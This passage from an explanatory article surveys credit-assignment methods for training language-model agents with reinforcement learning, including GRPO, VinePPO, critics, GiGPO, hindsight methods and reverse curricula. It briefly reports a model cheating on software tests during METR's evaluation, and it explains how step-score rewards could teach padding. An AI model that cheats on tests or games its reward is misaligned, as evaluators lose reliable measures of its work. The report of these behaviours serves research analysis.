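Here u is the rewarding outcome. If u is "won", the two openings get +0.4 and −0.4 again, however much detail the final state contains. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the average update is correct if u contains everything needed to predict the reward and the learner knows the true probabilities. They also proved that, for a task with one decision to learn and one final reward, using only the reward as u gives the lowest variance of any u that meets this condition.

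They tested the new method on a corridor version of the key-and-door task. As the key and door got farther apart, the original hindsight method and the standard methods got worse, but the new one continued to work well. The researchers also calculated the true gradient for these tasks and confirmed that the improvement came from more accurate updates. Only small tasks allow such exact calculations, so these results show much less about scale than those from Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

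Using only the size of the reward can also hide differences that matter, such as which of two objects worth the same number of points the learner collected. The method also credits rewards that arrive immediately after an action exactly as REINFORCE does, so when those rewards are noisy, the updates are noisy too, even with perfect hindsight probabilities. A later version applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well, and its variance is never higher than the original's when rewards are sparse. With a single reward at the end of the episode, this change affects only the last action.

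*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) addresses actions that matter only in combination. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gain. Each member receives the average amount it adds across every order in which the members could join. If a reward requires both a key and a door, whichever comes second adds the whole reward, so averaging over both orders gives each half the credit.

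The method defines these contributions using a causal model of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It gives them to the agent as rewards during the episode, without changing which policy is best. In the reported experiments, the credit matched the true causes of the rewards, and the agent learned some tasks on which earlier methods did not converge. But the exact calculation needs much more computation as the number of actions grows. Twenty actions have about a million possible combinations, so an episode with thousands of actions requires an approximation or a way to rule out most of those actions.

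## Why is a long task for a language-model agent harder than a long game?

A long task for a language-model agent can be harder to learn than a long game, even when it takes far fewer steps. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, while a language-model agent repairing a bug might take 60 turns. But OpenAI Five had 20 intermediate rewards and roughly half a billion games to learn from. An agent's developers often have only a pass or fail for each attempt, and far fewer attempts. The agent also works in an environment that is harder to observe, rerun and check than a game.

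### Comparing attempts at the same task

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a training run of this kind. The run started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 72 billion parameters. Each task came from a real Python project and included a written description of a problem, a copy of the code in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and tests that the code failed. On each turn, the model wrote a command, such as one that searches the files or edits a few lines, and then read the output. When it finished, it submitted its changes. The reward was 1 if the changed code passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, with a deduction for attempts that ran past a set number of turns.

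They turned these rewards into credit with a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times. If attempt i gets reward R_i, and the rewards in the group have mean R̄ and standard deviation σ, the credit for attempt i is

Â_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

Every token the model wrote during the attempt gets this same credit. GRPO is therefore a form of REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. It uses no critic, so developers don't have to train a second large network to judge very long texts.

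Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token in a successful attempt gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each token in a failed one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the model diagnosed the bug correctly in a failed attempt but then made a typing error in the fix, each token in the diagnosis gets the same −0.58 as the error.

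| Successes out of 8 | Reward minus mean: success / failure | Divided by σ: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Some versions of GRPO, including the one in Zhang's survey, don't divide by σ, so the tasks that the model solves about half the time have the most influence. Dividing by σ gives every group with mixed results the same total weight, so a lone success on a hard task counts for more. With this division, however, the update no longer follows the gradient of the average success rate.

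If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero, as with any group baseline. (Programs add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) At 64 turns per attempt, the model learns nothing from about 500 turns of work, even if some attempts came much closer to succeeding than others.

An agent often fails every attempt at a problem. Before training, Qwen succeeded on 11.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test set of 500 software problems. All ten attempts failed on 69% of the problems. That figure would have been about 30% if every problem were equally hard, but the successes clustered on the easier ones.

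Golubev and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed, and trained the model to reproduce them. This raised its score to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 35.7%, and a second stage that allowed twice as much text and twice as many turns raised it to 39.0%. On two newer sets of problems, the second stage made no clear difference. So uniform credit can teach an agent over dozens of turns, at least when the model already succeeds sometimes.

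An attempt's length also affects its influence on training. In the example with two successes, their total credit balances the total penalty for the six failures, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5. But Golubev and colleagues used a version that averages over tokens, so an attempt with twice as many tokens has twice the influence. Failures then outweigh successes if they run longer. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) reports that failures did run longer in its experiments.

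Developers commonly discard attempts that reach the length limit, to keep misleading failures out of the training data. Golubev and colleagues found this risky because many of those attempts had run long when the agent got stuck repeating itself. Discarding them removed the penalty for looping, so looping could become more frequent.

### How long an attempt is and what it costs

Zhang's survey gives typical ranges for several kinds of task:

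| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, one written answer | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

For software repair, the survey also cites a setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. (The token figure may be a cap and not an average. A common limit on how much text a model can read at once is 131,072 tokens, and Golubev and colleagues used a limit of about that size.)

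The length of an attempt varies widely between setups. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent running on GPT-4 averaged 14.7 turns on the problems it solved, and three-quarters of those attempts took 18 turns or fewer. Most attempts in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* used fewer than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Agents in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) could use up to 100 rounds and 128,000 tokens.

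The text an agent has to read doesn't have to grow with the number of turns. The agent in *Context as a Tool* (2025) condensed its own history as it worked, and the text it had to read stayed below 32,000 tokens on average even after 100 rounds. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that the number of steps a task needs is separate from how much text a model can read at once. Condensing the history adds another kind of decision that needs credit, because a detail the agent drops at turn 10 may be the one it needs at turn 80.

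Each training attempt takes longer to start for a language-model agent than for a program playing Go, so it is harder to collect as many. AlphaGo Zero started about 19 new games a second. According to Zhang, resetting an agent's environment takes seconds to minutes, because the computer has to start a sandbox or a browser and load the code. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 resets would take 35 days one after another, so developers run many sandboxes in parallel. Golubev and colleagues ran a little over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 3,000 attempts in each round at first and 1,000 later, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 300,000 attempts. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games.

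Longer tasks can cost far more. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model and let each run spend up to $10,000 on computing and operating costs, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. If developers trained an agent on runs that expensive, one group of eight could cost $80,000, and pass-or-fail results would provide at most eight bits of information. (METR measured the size of each improvement, which provides more.)

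The compute needed for long attempts also limits rollouts. Running 800 continuations of each of two actions at a single turn is enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in their success rates. If each continuation uses 65,000 tokens, about half of a 131,000-token attempt, this comparison takes about 100 million tokens.

### Six ways the environment differs

Zhang lists six "diagnostics", which are conditions that make it hard to tell what an action contributed. The survey compares agents with models that write out a single solution to a mathematics problem, but the list is also useful for comparing agents with games. The last column shows how many of 42 papers on credit assignment proposed a method that explicitly addresses each condition. (Those counts show what researchers have worked on, not how common or serious each problem is.)

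| Diagnostic | In Go | In an agent's task | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure: the same record can lead to different futures | the rules fix the next position | a server may time out, or a web page may have changed | 24 |
| Partial observability: the record omits something relevant | both players see the board | the agent sees only what its commands print | 10 |
| Limited replay: nobody can return to the exact situation | a program copies the board | possible in some sandboxes, impossible after sending an email | 19 |
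| Heterogeneous actions: actions differ in kind | nearly every action places one stone | plans, searches, edits, messages | 20 |
| Weak local verifiability: no reliable check on a single step | no check either | tests may show little until the work is nearly done | 32 |
| Agent coupling: one agent's action changes what others do | the opponent can be a copy of the program | users and other agents react in their own ways | 7 |

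Hidden information makes it unclear whether an action that looks bad afterwards was a mistake. Zhang distinguishes three possibilities. The agent may have had the information and chosen badly, it may have had no way to get the information, or it may have been sensibly gathering information that turned out not to help. If the attempt fails, uniform credit penalizes the action equally in all three cases. Hidden information alone is not enough to make learning fail, since Dota 2 and StarCraft II also hide most of what the opponent is doing.

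In a well-built sandbox, a program can save the files and running processes and return to them later, much as AlphaProof returns to an earlier state of a proof. But restoring the environment doesn't restore the model. Zhang reports a 2026 finding by Matteson that feeding the same text back into a model is not equivalent to resuming its exact internal state, and that the difference adds noise to estimates of each token's credit. The survey recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much their results differ, because an estimated effect smaller than that difference could be noise.

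Actions also vary widely in length. A ten-token command that opens the right file can determine whether an attempt succeeds, while the next turn might write 2,000 tokens of routine code. GRPO applies the same credit to every token, so the routine turn contributes 200 times as many terms to the update. The extra terms add noise to the update but don't bias its average, since the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

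The lack of intermediate checks doesn't clearly separate agent tasks from games, because nobody can check a Go move in the middle of a game either. Go programs rely on a value function and search instead, and both take a lot of computation for an agent. In mathematics, a program or a person can often check each line of a solution.

Zhang's list omits two differences. One is the supply of episodes, since every software task needs a project, a problem and working tests. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 tasks and kept only about a third after removing those with unclear descriptions, overly large changes, or tests that gave different results when repeated.

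An agent also has no equal opponent to keep its success rate near one half. Golubev and colleagues approximated such an opponent in their second stage by removing tasks that the agent had never solved or had solved more than about two-thirds of the time. This keeps the results informative, but the agent gets no practice on problems just beyond its reach.

### Is the signal a hundred times weaker?

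Zhang's survey estimates that with 100 turns and a single pass-or-fail outcome, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn, but also says that no such multiplier applies to every task. A simple model shows when the estimate holds.

Suppose the agent flips a coin on every turn to choose between two options, and half its attempts succeed. With a baseline, each attempt adds +1 or −1 to the estimate for a given turn, as in the three-move game. The noise is therefore about the same whether the attempt has one turn or 100. The signal is δ, the difference the choice makes to the chance of success. The number of attempts needed with each option is again 2/δ².

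| What decides success | Effect of a turn that matters | Signal compared with the first row | Attempts with each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single decision | 50 points | – | 8 |
| 100 turns that each add the same small amount | 0.5 points | 100 times weaker | 80,000 |
| 100 turns, most of which must be right | 8 points | 6 times weaker | about 310 |
| 100 turns, of which five matter | 10 points | 5 times weaker | 200 |
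| 100 turns, of which one matters | 50 points | the same | 8 |

The figure of 100 is right only if the same total effect is spread evenly over all the turns. That assumption fits poorly with Zhang's own account of agents' tasks, in which most turns are routine and a few "bifurcation points", such as choosing a debugging strategy, determine the outcome. If that account is correct, the loss of signal is closer to the values in the last two rows.

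The eight attempts in the last row are somewhat too few, because the learner doesn't know which turn matters. With a two-standard-error test, about five of the 99 irrelevant turns will appear to matter by chance, so the learner needs more attempts to identify the turn that actually matters.

Zhang also assumes that every action adds the same amount of noise to the update, but most of what an agent writes is predictable. A choice that the model makes 99% of the time adds about 4% as much variance as a 50/50 choice, so counting all 131,000 tokens as separate decisions greatly overstates the noise.

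The experimental evidence is mixed. The survey cites one study in which a standard method failed to learn multi-turn tasks from final results, and another in which agents fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions. But the software agent that improved from 20.5% to 39.0% did so with uniform credit, so the signal doesn't always collapse at this length.

### When a log can't show whether an action helped

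More attempts reduce noise, but they don't help if the record lacks the necessary information. Zhang proves this with a small example. A hidden coin Z comes up 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent takes action A, which always equals Z, and the reward is always 1. The text before the action is the same every time. (Z might be a setting that the agent's software uses to choose between two commands but doesn't write to the log.)

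Half the entries in the log show action 1 followed by success, and the other half show action 0 followed by success. To find out whether action 1 is better than action 0, an analyst needs to know what the other action would have done in each case. Here are two worlds that produce exactly the same log:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, action 1 (in the log) | 1 | 1 |
| Z = 1, action 0 (never tried) | 0 | 1 |
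| Z = 0, action 1 (never tried) | 1 | 0 |
| Z = 0, action 0 (in the log) | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward for action 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average reward for action 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credit for choosing action 1 over action 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Action 1 is better in the first world and worse in the second. Since the logs are identical, no method that uses only the logs can tell the two worlds apart, no matter how many entries the logs contain or how capable the model reading them is.

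An experiment can tell the two worlds apart. If the analyst restores the situation with Z = 1 and tries action 0, the action fails in the first world and succeeds in the second. Zhang also proves more generally that if an evaluator restores the same state before each action and keeps everything else about the continuation the same, the average difference between the results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect.

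Choosing the action at random also works, even without restoring anything. If the agent ignores Z and flips its own coin, action 1 succeeds every time in the first world and half the time in the second. A language model normally picks its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text it has read, so the hidden state can affect its choice of action only through what that text reveals. GRPO can therefore learn by comparing many fresh attempts, even without access to the hidden state.

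The problem the proof identifies arises when the choice of action depended on something missing from the record. This can happen in logs of human work or of agents whose software makes unrecorded choices. So the proof is not an objection to training on final results, but it does limit what a language model can establish by reading a finished transcript and judging which steps helped.

### How long are the tasks that agents now complete?

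Agents take on long tasks despite these difficulties. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. This differs from the horizon in reinforcement learning, which counts the agent's decisions rather than human hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR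 considered none of these values reliable.

The recent figures are very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

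Equal multiples of human time don't add equal amounts of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

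Figures from actual work are lower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimates of how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

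At OpenAI, agents still failed on slightly more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, while METR's benchmark put the task length at which a leading model succeeds half the time at 16 hours or more. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differ and researchers choose what to delegate, but other evidence supports this argument. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

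Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas real work often depends on other people and has goals that change along the way. The properties of benchmark tasks also make them suitable for training with a pass or fail at the end, so agents may do better on benchmarks partly because developers can train them on similar tasks.

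## Do methods that divide credit among an agent's steps work?

They usually do in short simulated tasks. Most published methods beat GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same credit, some by ten points or more. But few tests run past 30 turns, and part of the reported gain comes from other differences in training.

A final result can't show which steps mattered, so each method needs more information. That information can come from running the agent again, training a second model to judge the steps, comparing several attempts at the same task, or looking more closely at how an attempt ended.

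### Running the model again from the middle

Rollouts are the most direct way to value a step. The program has the model finish the task several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for mathematics problems. Their program feeds each partial solution back into the model, which completes it K times (nine by default). If R_k is 1 when completion k reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a partial solution and the credit for the next step are

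V̂(s_t) = (R_1 + … + R_K)/K

Â_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

Suppose three of nine completions started just before a step succeed, and seven of nine started just after it do. Every token in that step gets a credit of 4/9, or +0.44, even if the original solution went wrong later. The model doesn't train on the extra completions, which only supply the success rates.

Researchers compared VinePPO with PPO, which gets its values from a critic, and kept every other setting the same. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a set of grade-school problems and a set of competition problems. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy on both sets. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. Even so, it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one.

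The comparison between VinePPO and GRPO is less even. Both methods trained on 64 attempts per problem, but VinePPO also generated extra completions that aren't included in that count. GRPO could have used those completions as additional attempts.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested PPO's critic against estimates of each partial solution's true value, which they made from 256 completions. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results, which is good by the usual measure, but for most of the training it picked the best of five possible next steps only about as often as chance. Most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success, so a critic could probably predict well by recognizing easy problems. By contrast, TD-Gammon's estimates were often inaccurate, but it ranked moves well because its errors on similar positions mostly canceled.

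Nine completions also give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 17 percentage points when the true chance of success is 50%. VinePPO's values came within 5 points of the reference value 70% to 90% of the time, while the critic's accuracy rose slowly to 65%. But nine results can't average within 5 points of 50%, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, so most of VinePPO's accurate values must be for steps where success was already nearly certain or nearly impossible.

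This method suits written mathematics because the state is just the text so far. For an agent that takes 60 turns to repair a bug, running nine continuations from every turn would mean 540 continuations. Each would cover half the task on average, so judging one attempt would take as much work as 270 full attempts. The program would also have to save and restore the sandbox at every turn.

Running rollouts from fewer places reduces the compute needed. Zhang describes two such methods for mathematics. SPO cuts a solution into segments where the reasoning moves to a new subproblem, and estimates values only at those points. TEMPO builds a tree that branches at decision points, then passes the results from the leaves back towards the root.

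### Learned step scores

A developer can also train a model to predict the results of the rollouts. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and Zhang argues that this is a form of credit assignment. Math-Shepherd, an early example, sampled continuations from each step and labeled the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. It then trained the scoring model on those labels.

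*AgentPRM* (2025) adapts the idea to agents, whose steps are often neither correct nor incorrect. Opening a file isn't a mistake, but it may not help. AgentPRM therefore scores a step by its "promise", the probability of eventual success after taking it, which is the action value Q(s,a). It also considers "progress", which concerns how successive steps depend on one another. If M(s,a) is the model's score and Q̂(s,a) is an estimate of the action value, training reduces

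½(M(s,a) − Q̂(s,a))²

Step scores can go wrong in the same way as rewards for capturing chess pieces. Suppose a wrong solution has nine harmless steps that score 0.9 each and one fatal error that scores 0.1. It totals 8.2, while a correct solution with five steps at 0.95 each totals only 4.75, so a model that maximizes the total learns to pad its answers. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so the wrong solution gets 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.95. This removes the reward for padding, but the scoring model still has to recognize the fatal step.

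### The return of critics

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek got strong results with GRPO in early 2025. Critics take extra memory, and their estimates were unreliable. Several papers in 2025 and 2026 then reported that methods with critics beat GRPO, but most compared them at a single batch size (the number of attempts that go into each update).

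Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same update rule and differed in how they calculated credit. For PPO, they set the λ of generalized advantage estimation according to the episode's length H:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

In long episodes, a fixed λ gives the final result almost no weight in the credit for early actions. Under this rule, its weight at the first step stays close to e^(−1/α), which is 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. The credit for early actions therefore never depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates.

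In the agent experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete tasks by typing commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests determined whether it had succeeded. Attempts averaged 26 to 30 turns, with a limit of 64. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points. With 2,048, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

The critic saved computing at small batch sizes. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. But at 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. In mathematics, where the model wrote a single answer of at most 4,096 tokens, PPO lost its lead at smaller batches.

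Each agent result comes from one training run. During training, the critic also received the hidden tests and the state the agent was supposed to produce, much as AlphaStar's critic received information about the opponent's units. The critic was pretrained for 250 updates with 64 attempts each. Including those 16,000 attempts, PPO used 41,600 in total, still well under half of GRPO's 102,400.

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient. With B attempts per update, the expected cosine of the angle between them is roughly

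c/√(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures the noise and c measures how well the average update is aimed (1 is perfect). A critic lowers ν, but its errors also lower c, and a larger batch can't repair c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts the cosines are 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 they are 0.80 and 0.95. The two methods are equal at 1,500.

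The researchers measured these quantities in simple control tasks. For a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 steps to 200. In a pendulum task, the batch GRPO needed to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic grew from 4 episodes when each lasted 5 steps to 256 when each lasted 25, and 65,536 when each lasted 200.

It is less clear whether critics can be made more accurate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the errors of ordinary critics don't fall reliably as the critic gets larger, and vary a lot between runs that differ only in random seed. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its critics explained more of the variation in results than PPO's did, based on one run at each of two model sizes.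 VinePPO's test suggests that this measure is weak evidence of a critic's accuracy, since a critic can score well on it and still be unable to choose between steps.

### Comparing actions from the same state

When an agent attempts a task eight times, several attempts often pass through the same situation and then do different things. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which uses these coincidences as free experiments. It finds states that occur more than once in the group and compares what happened after each action taken there. As *State2State* (2026) explains, this needs no extra rollouts. The total credit for an action is

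A = A_episode + ω · A_step

The first term is the ordinary GRPO credit, and ω sets the weight of the second. GiGPO computes the second term by discounting the final result by the number of steps remaining and then comparing it with the average for all actions taken from the same state.

Suppose an agent looking for an apple opens a drawer, finds nothing, returns to where it was, opens the fridge and succeeds. GRPO gives both actions the same credit. If the drawer came 10 steps before the end and the fridge 6, a discount of 0.95 per step gives them 0.60 and 0.74. The average is 0.67, so the step credits are −0.07 for the drawer and +0.07 for the fridge, before any rescaling. (The agent's situation isn't quite the same the second time, because it now knows the drawer is empty. A method that matches states by what the agent currently sees ignores that difference.)

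GiGPO was tested in two simulated environments that nearly all later papers also use. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks described in text, with a limit of 50 steps. In WebShop, it finds and buys a product on a mock shopping site, usually within 15 steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO.

These environments suit the method unusually well because their states recur often. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that only 8.1% of steps in ALFWorld and 11.9% in WebShop had no match in the group. In AppWorld, a more complex environment where agents operate apps through code, the average state appeared about twice, which leaves one other action to compare with. An agent editing a large program may rarely return to exactly the same state.

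### Using hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment compares an action's probability before and after the outcome is known. It originally needed a separate model to estimate the second probability. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model instead. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each action the agent took.

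The hindsight ratio should divide an action's hindsight probability by its ordinary probability. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt, and this shortcut can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a decisive action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the outcome is known. The correct ratios are 1 for the routine action and 3 for the decisive one. The average hindsight probability is 0.75, so HCAPO's ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. HCAPO limits the damage by never lowering an action's credit below the GRPO level in a successful attempt.

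Despite this, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Spreading credit over neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. One possible reason for the gains is that the extra term also changes the updates in ways that have little to do with hindsight.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the shortcut by assuming that every action has a fixed effect. If Φ(s) is the chance of success from state s, and s′ is the state the action leads to, Bayes' rule gives

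hindsight ratio = Φ(s′)/Φ(s)

GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the credit. In the three-move game, the strong opening gets log(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 and the weak one log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. To estimate Φ, the program merges all the attempts at a task into one graph, with identical states as a single point. It then works backwards from successes and failures, using how often the agent took each action:

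Φ(s) = γ · (average of Φ(s′) over the actions taken from s)

The discount γ makes long detours less valuable. The result is a small table of state values, learned from a single group of attempts. A useful step in a failed attempt can therefore get credit if another attempt went through the same state and succeeded.

On ALFWorld, GraphHCA beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points and the best earlier step-level method by up to 4.7. It needs no extra pass through the language model, whereas Zhu and colleagues timed HCAPO's credit calculation at about 10 seconds. But it depends on recurring states as much as GiGPO does, and its formula for the ratio is no longer exact if the same action can have different effects.

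### Summaries and verifiers

Agents on long tasks often have to summarize their history to make room for more text. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, the agent writes each summary and also cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The method uses those citations as a first guess at which turns deserve credit.

An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the program checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same turn if they return mostly the same documents.

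| Which attempts cite the turn | Change to its credit |
|---|---|
| At least two successful ones and no failed ones | largest boost in successful attempts |
| Both successful and failed ones | none |
| At least two failed ones and no successful ones | larger penalty |
| No attempt | none |

Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Self-Credit beat the next-best training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. But the test had only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions, respectively. At a success rate near 50%, a single score on 83 questions has a standard error of 5.5 points. Gains of 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation.

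The verifier can also provide more information than pass or fail. A program that checks a flight booking might test whether the booking exists, is within budget and has the right route. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the result of each check and traces it to the action that changed or revealed the relevant fact. If the agent booked a flight to the wrong city, the action that chose the city gets the extra blame. When the evidence is ambiguous, the method uses the ordinary GRPO credit.

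KataGo's ownership predictions similarly split the result of a Go game into 361 parts. VICT needs no critic or extra attempts, but someone has to rewrite the verifier to show each check, then confirm that the checks still add up to the original verdict. VICT helps little when a human judge only says yes or no.

### Starting near the goal

A reverse curriculum makes credit assignment easier by shortening the episodes. Training starts close to the end of a successful run and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. Random play almost never opens the silent 20-step combination lock. But if the first 19 choices are already correct, the agent needs at most two attempts to learn the last one. Moving back one step at a time, it needs at most 40 attempts to learn the whole lock.

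The method needs a successful run to start from, and for the lock, that run already contains the combination. The method is worth using only if what the agent learns transfers to tasks without such a run.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this curriculum with rollouts. From each starting point, the agent takes a few actions, and the program groups the runs by where they end up. It then continues the task to the end several times from each endpoint. The first few actions get credit for reaching a good endpoint, and the later ones for succeeding from there.

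Suppose three runs reach endpoint X, from which 75% of completions succeed, and one reaches endpoint Y, from which 25% succeed. The average success rate across the four runs is 62.5%, so the actions leading to X get +0.125 and those leading to Y get −0.375. If one of four completions from Y succeeds, that completion gets +1 because the other three failed. An agent can therefore learn both to avoid a bad position and to recover from one.

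Once the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning, a second stage starts it from states it has reached by itself. This exposes it to more of its own mistakes, few of which appear in the reference runs.

### How much of the gain comes from credit?

The table shows success rates, in percent, for versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
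|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| VICT | 91.0 | – | 81.7 | – |
| Reverse curriculum | 90.1 | 96.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

These results are not clear evidence of steady progress from better credit assignment, because the later papers use the same GRPO figures as the GiGPO paper, while their own methods ran with different code, training lengths and ways of choosing the final model.

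The last row shows how much this matters. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced GACA, which mixes GRPO's credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO's credit for each step. It gives more weight to the step credit when the agent's response was less predictable than usual for that attempt. The paper also tested simpler versions with the same code:

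| Credit used in training | Success on ALFWorld, 1.5B |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
| Equal mix | 93.1% |
| GACA's variable mix | 96.9% |
| Same, with the unpredictability scores shuffled among steps | 88.5% |

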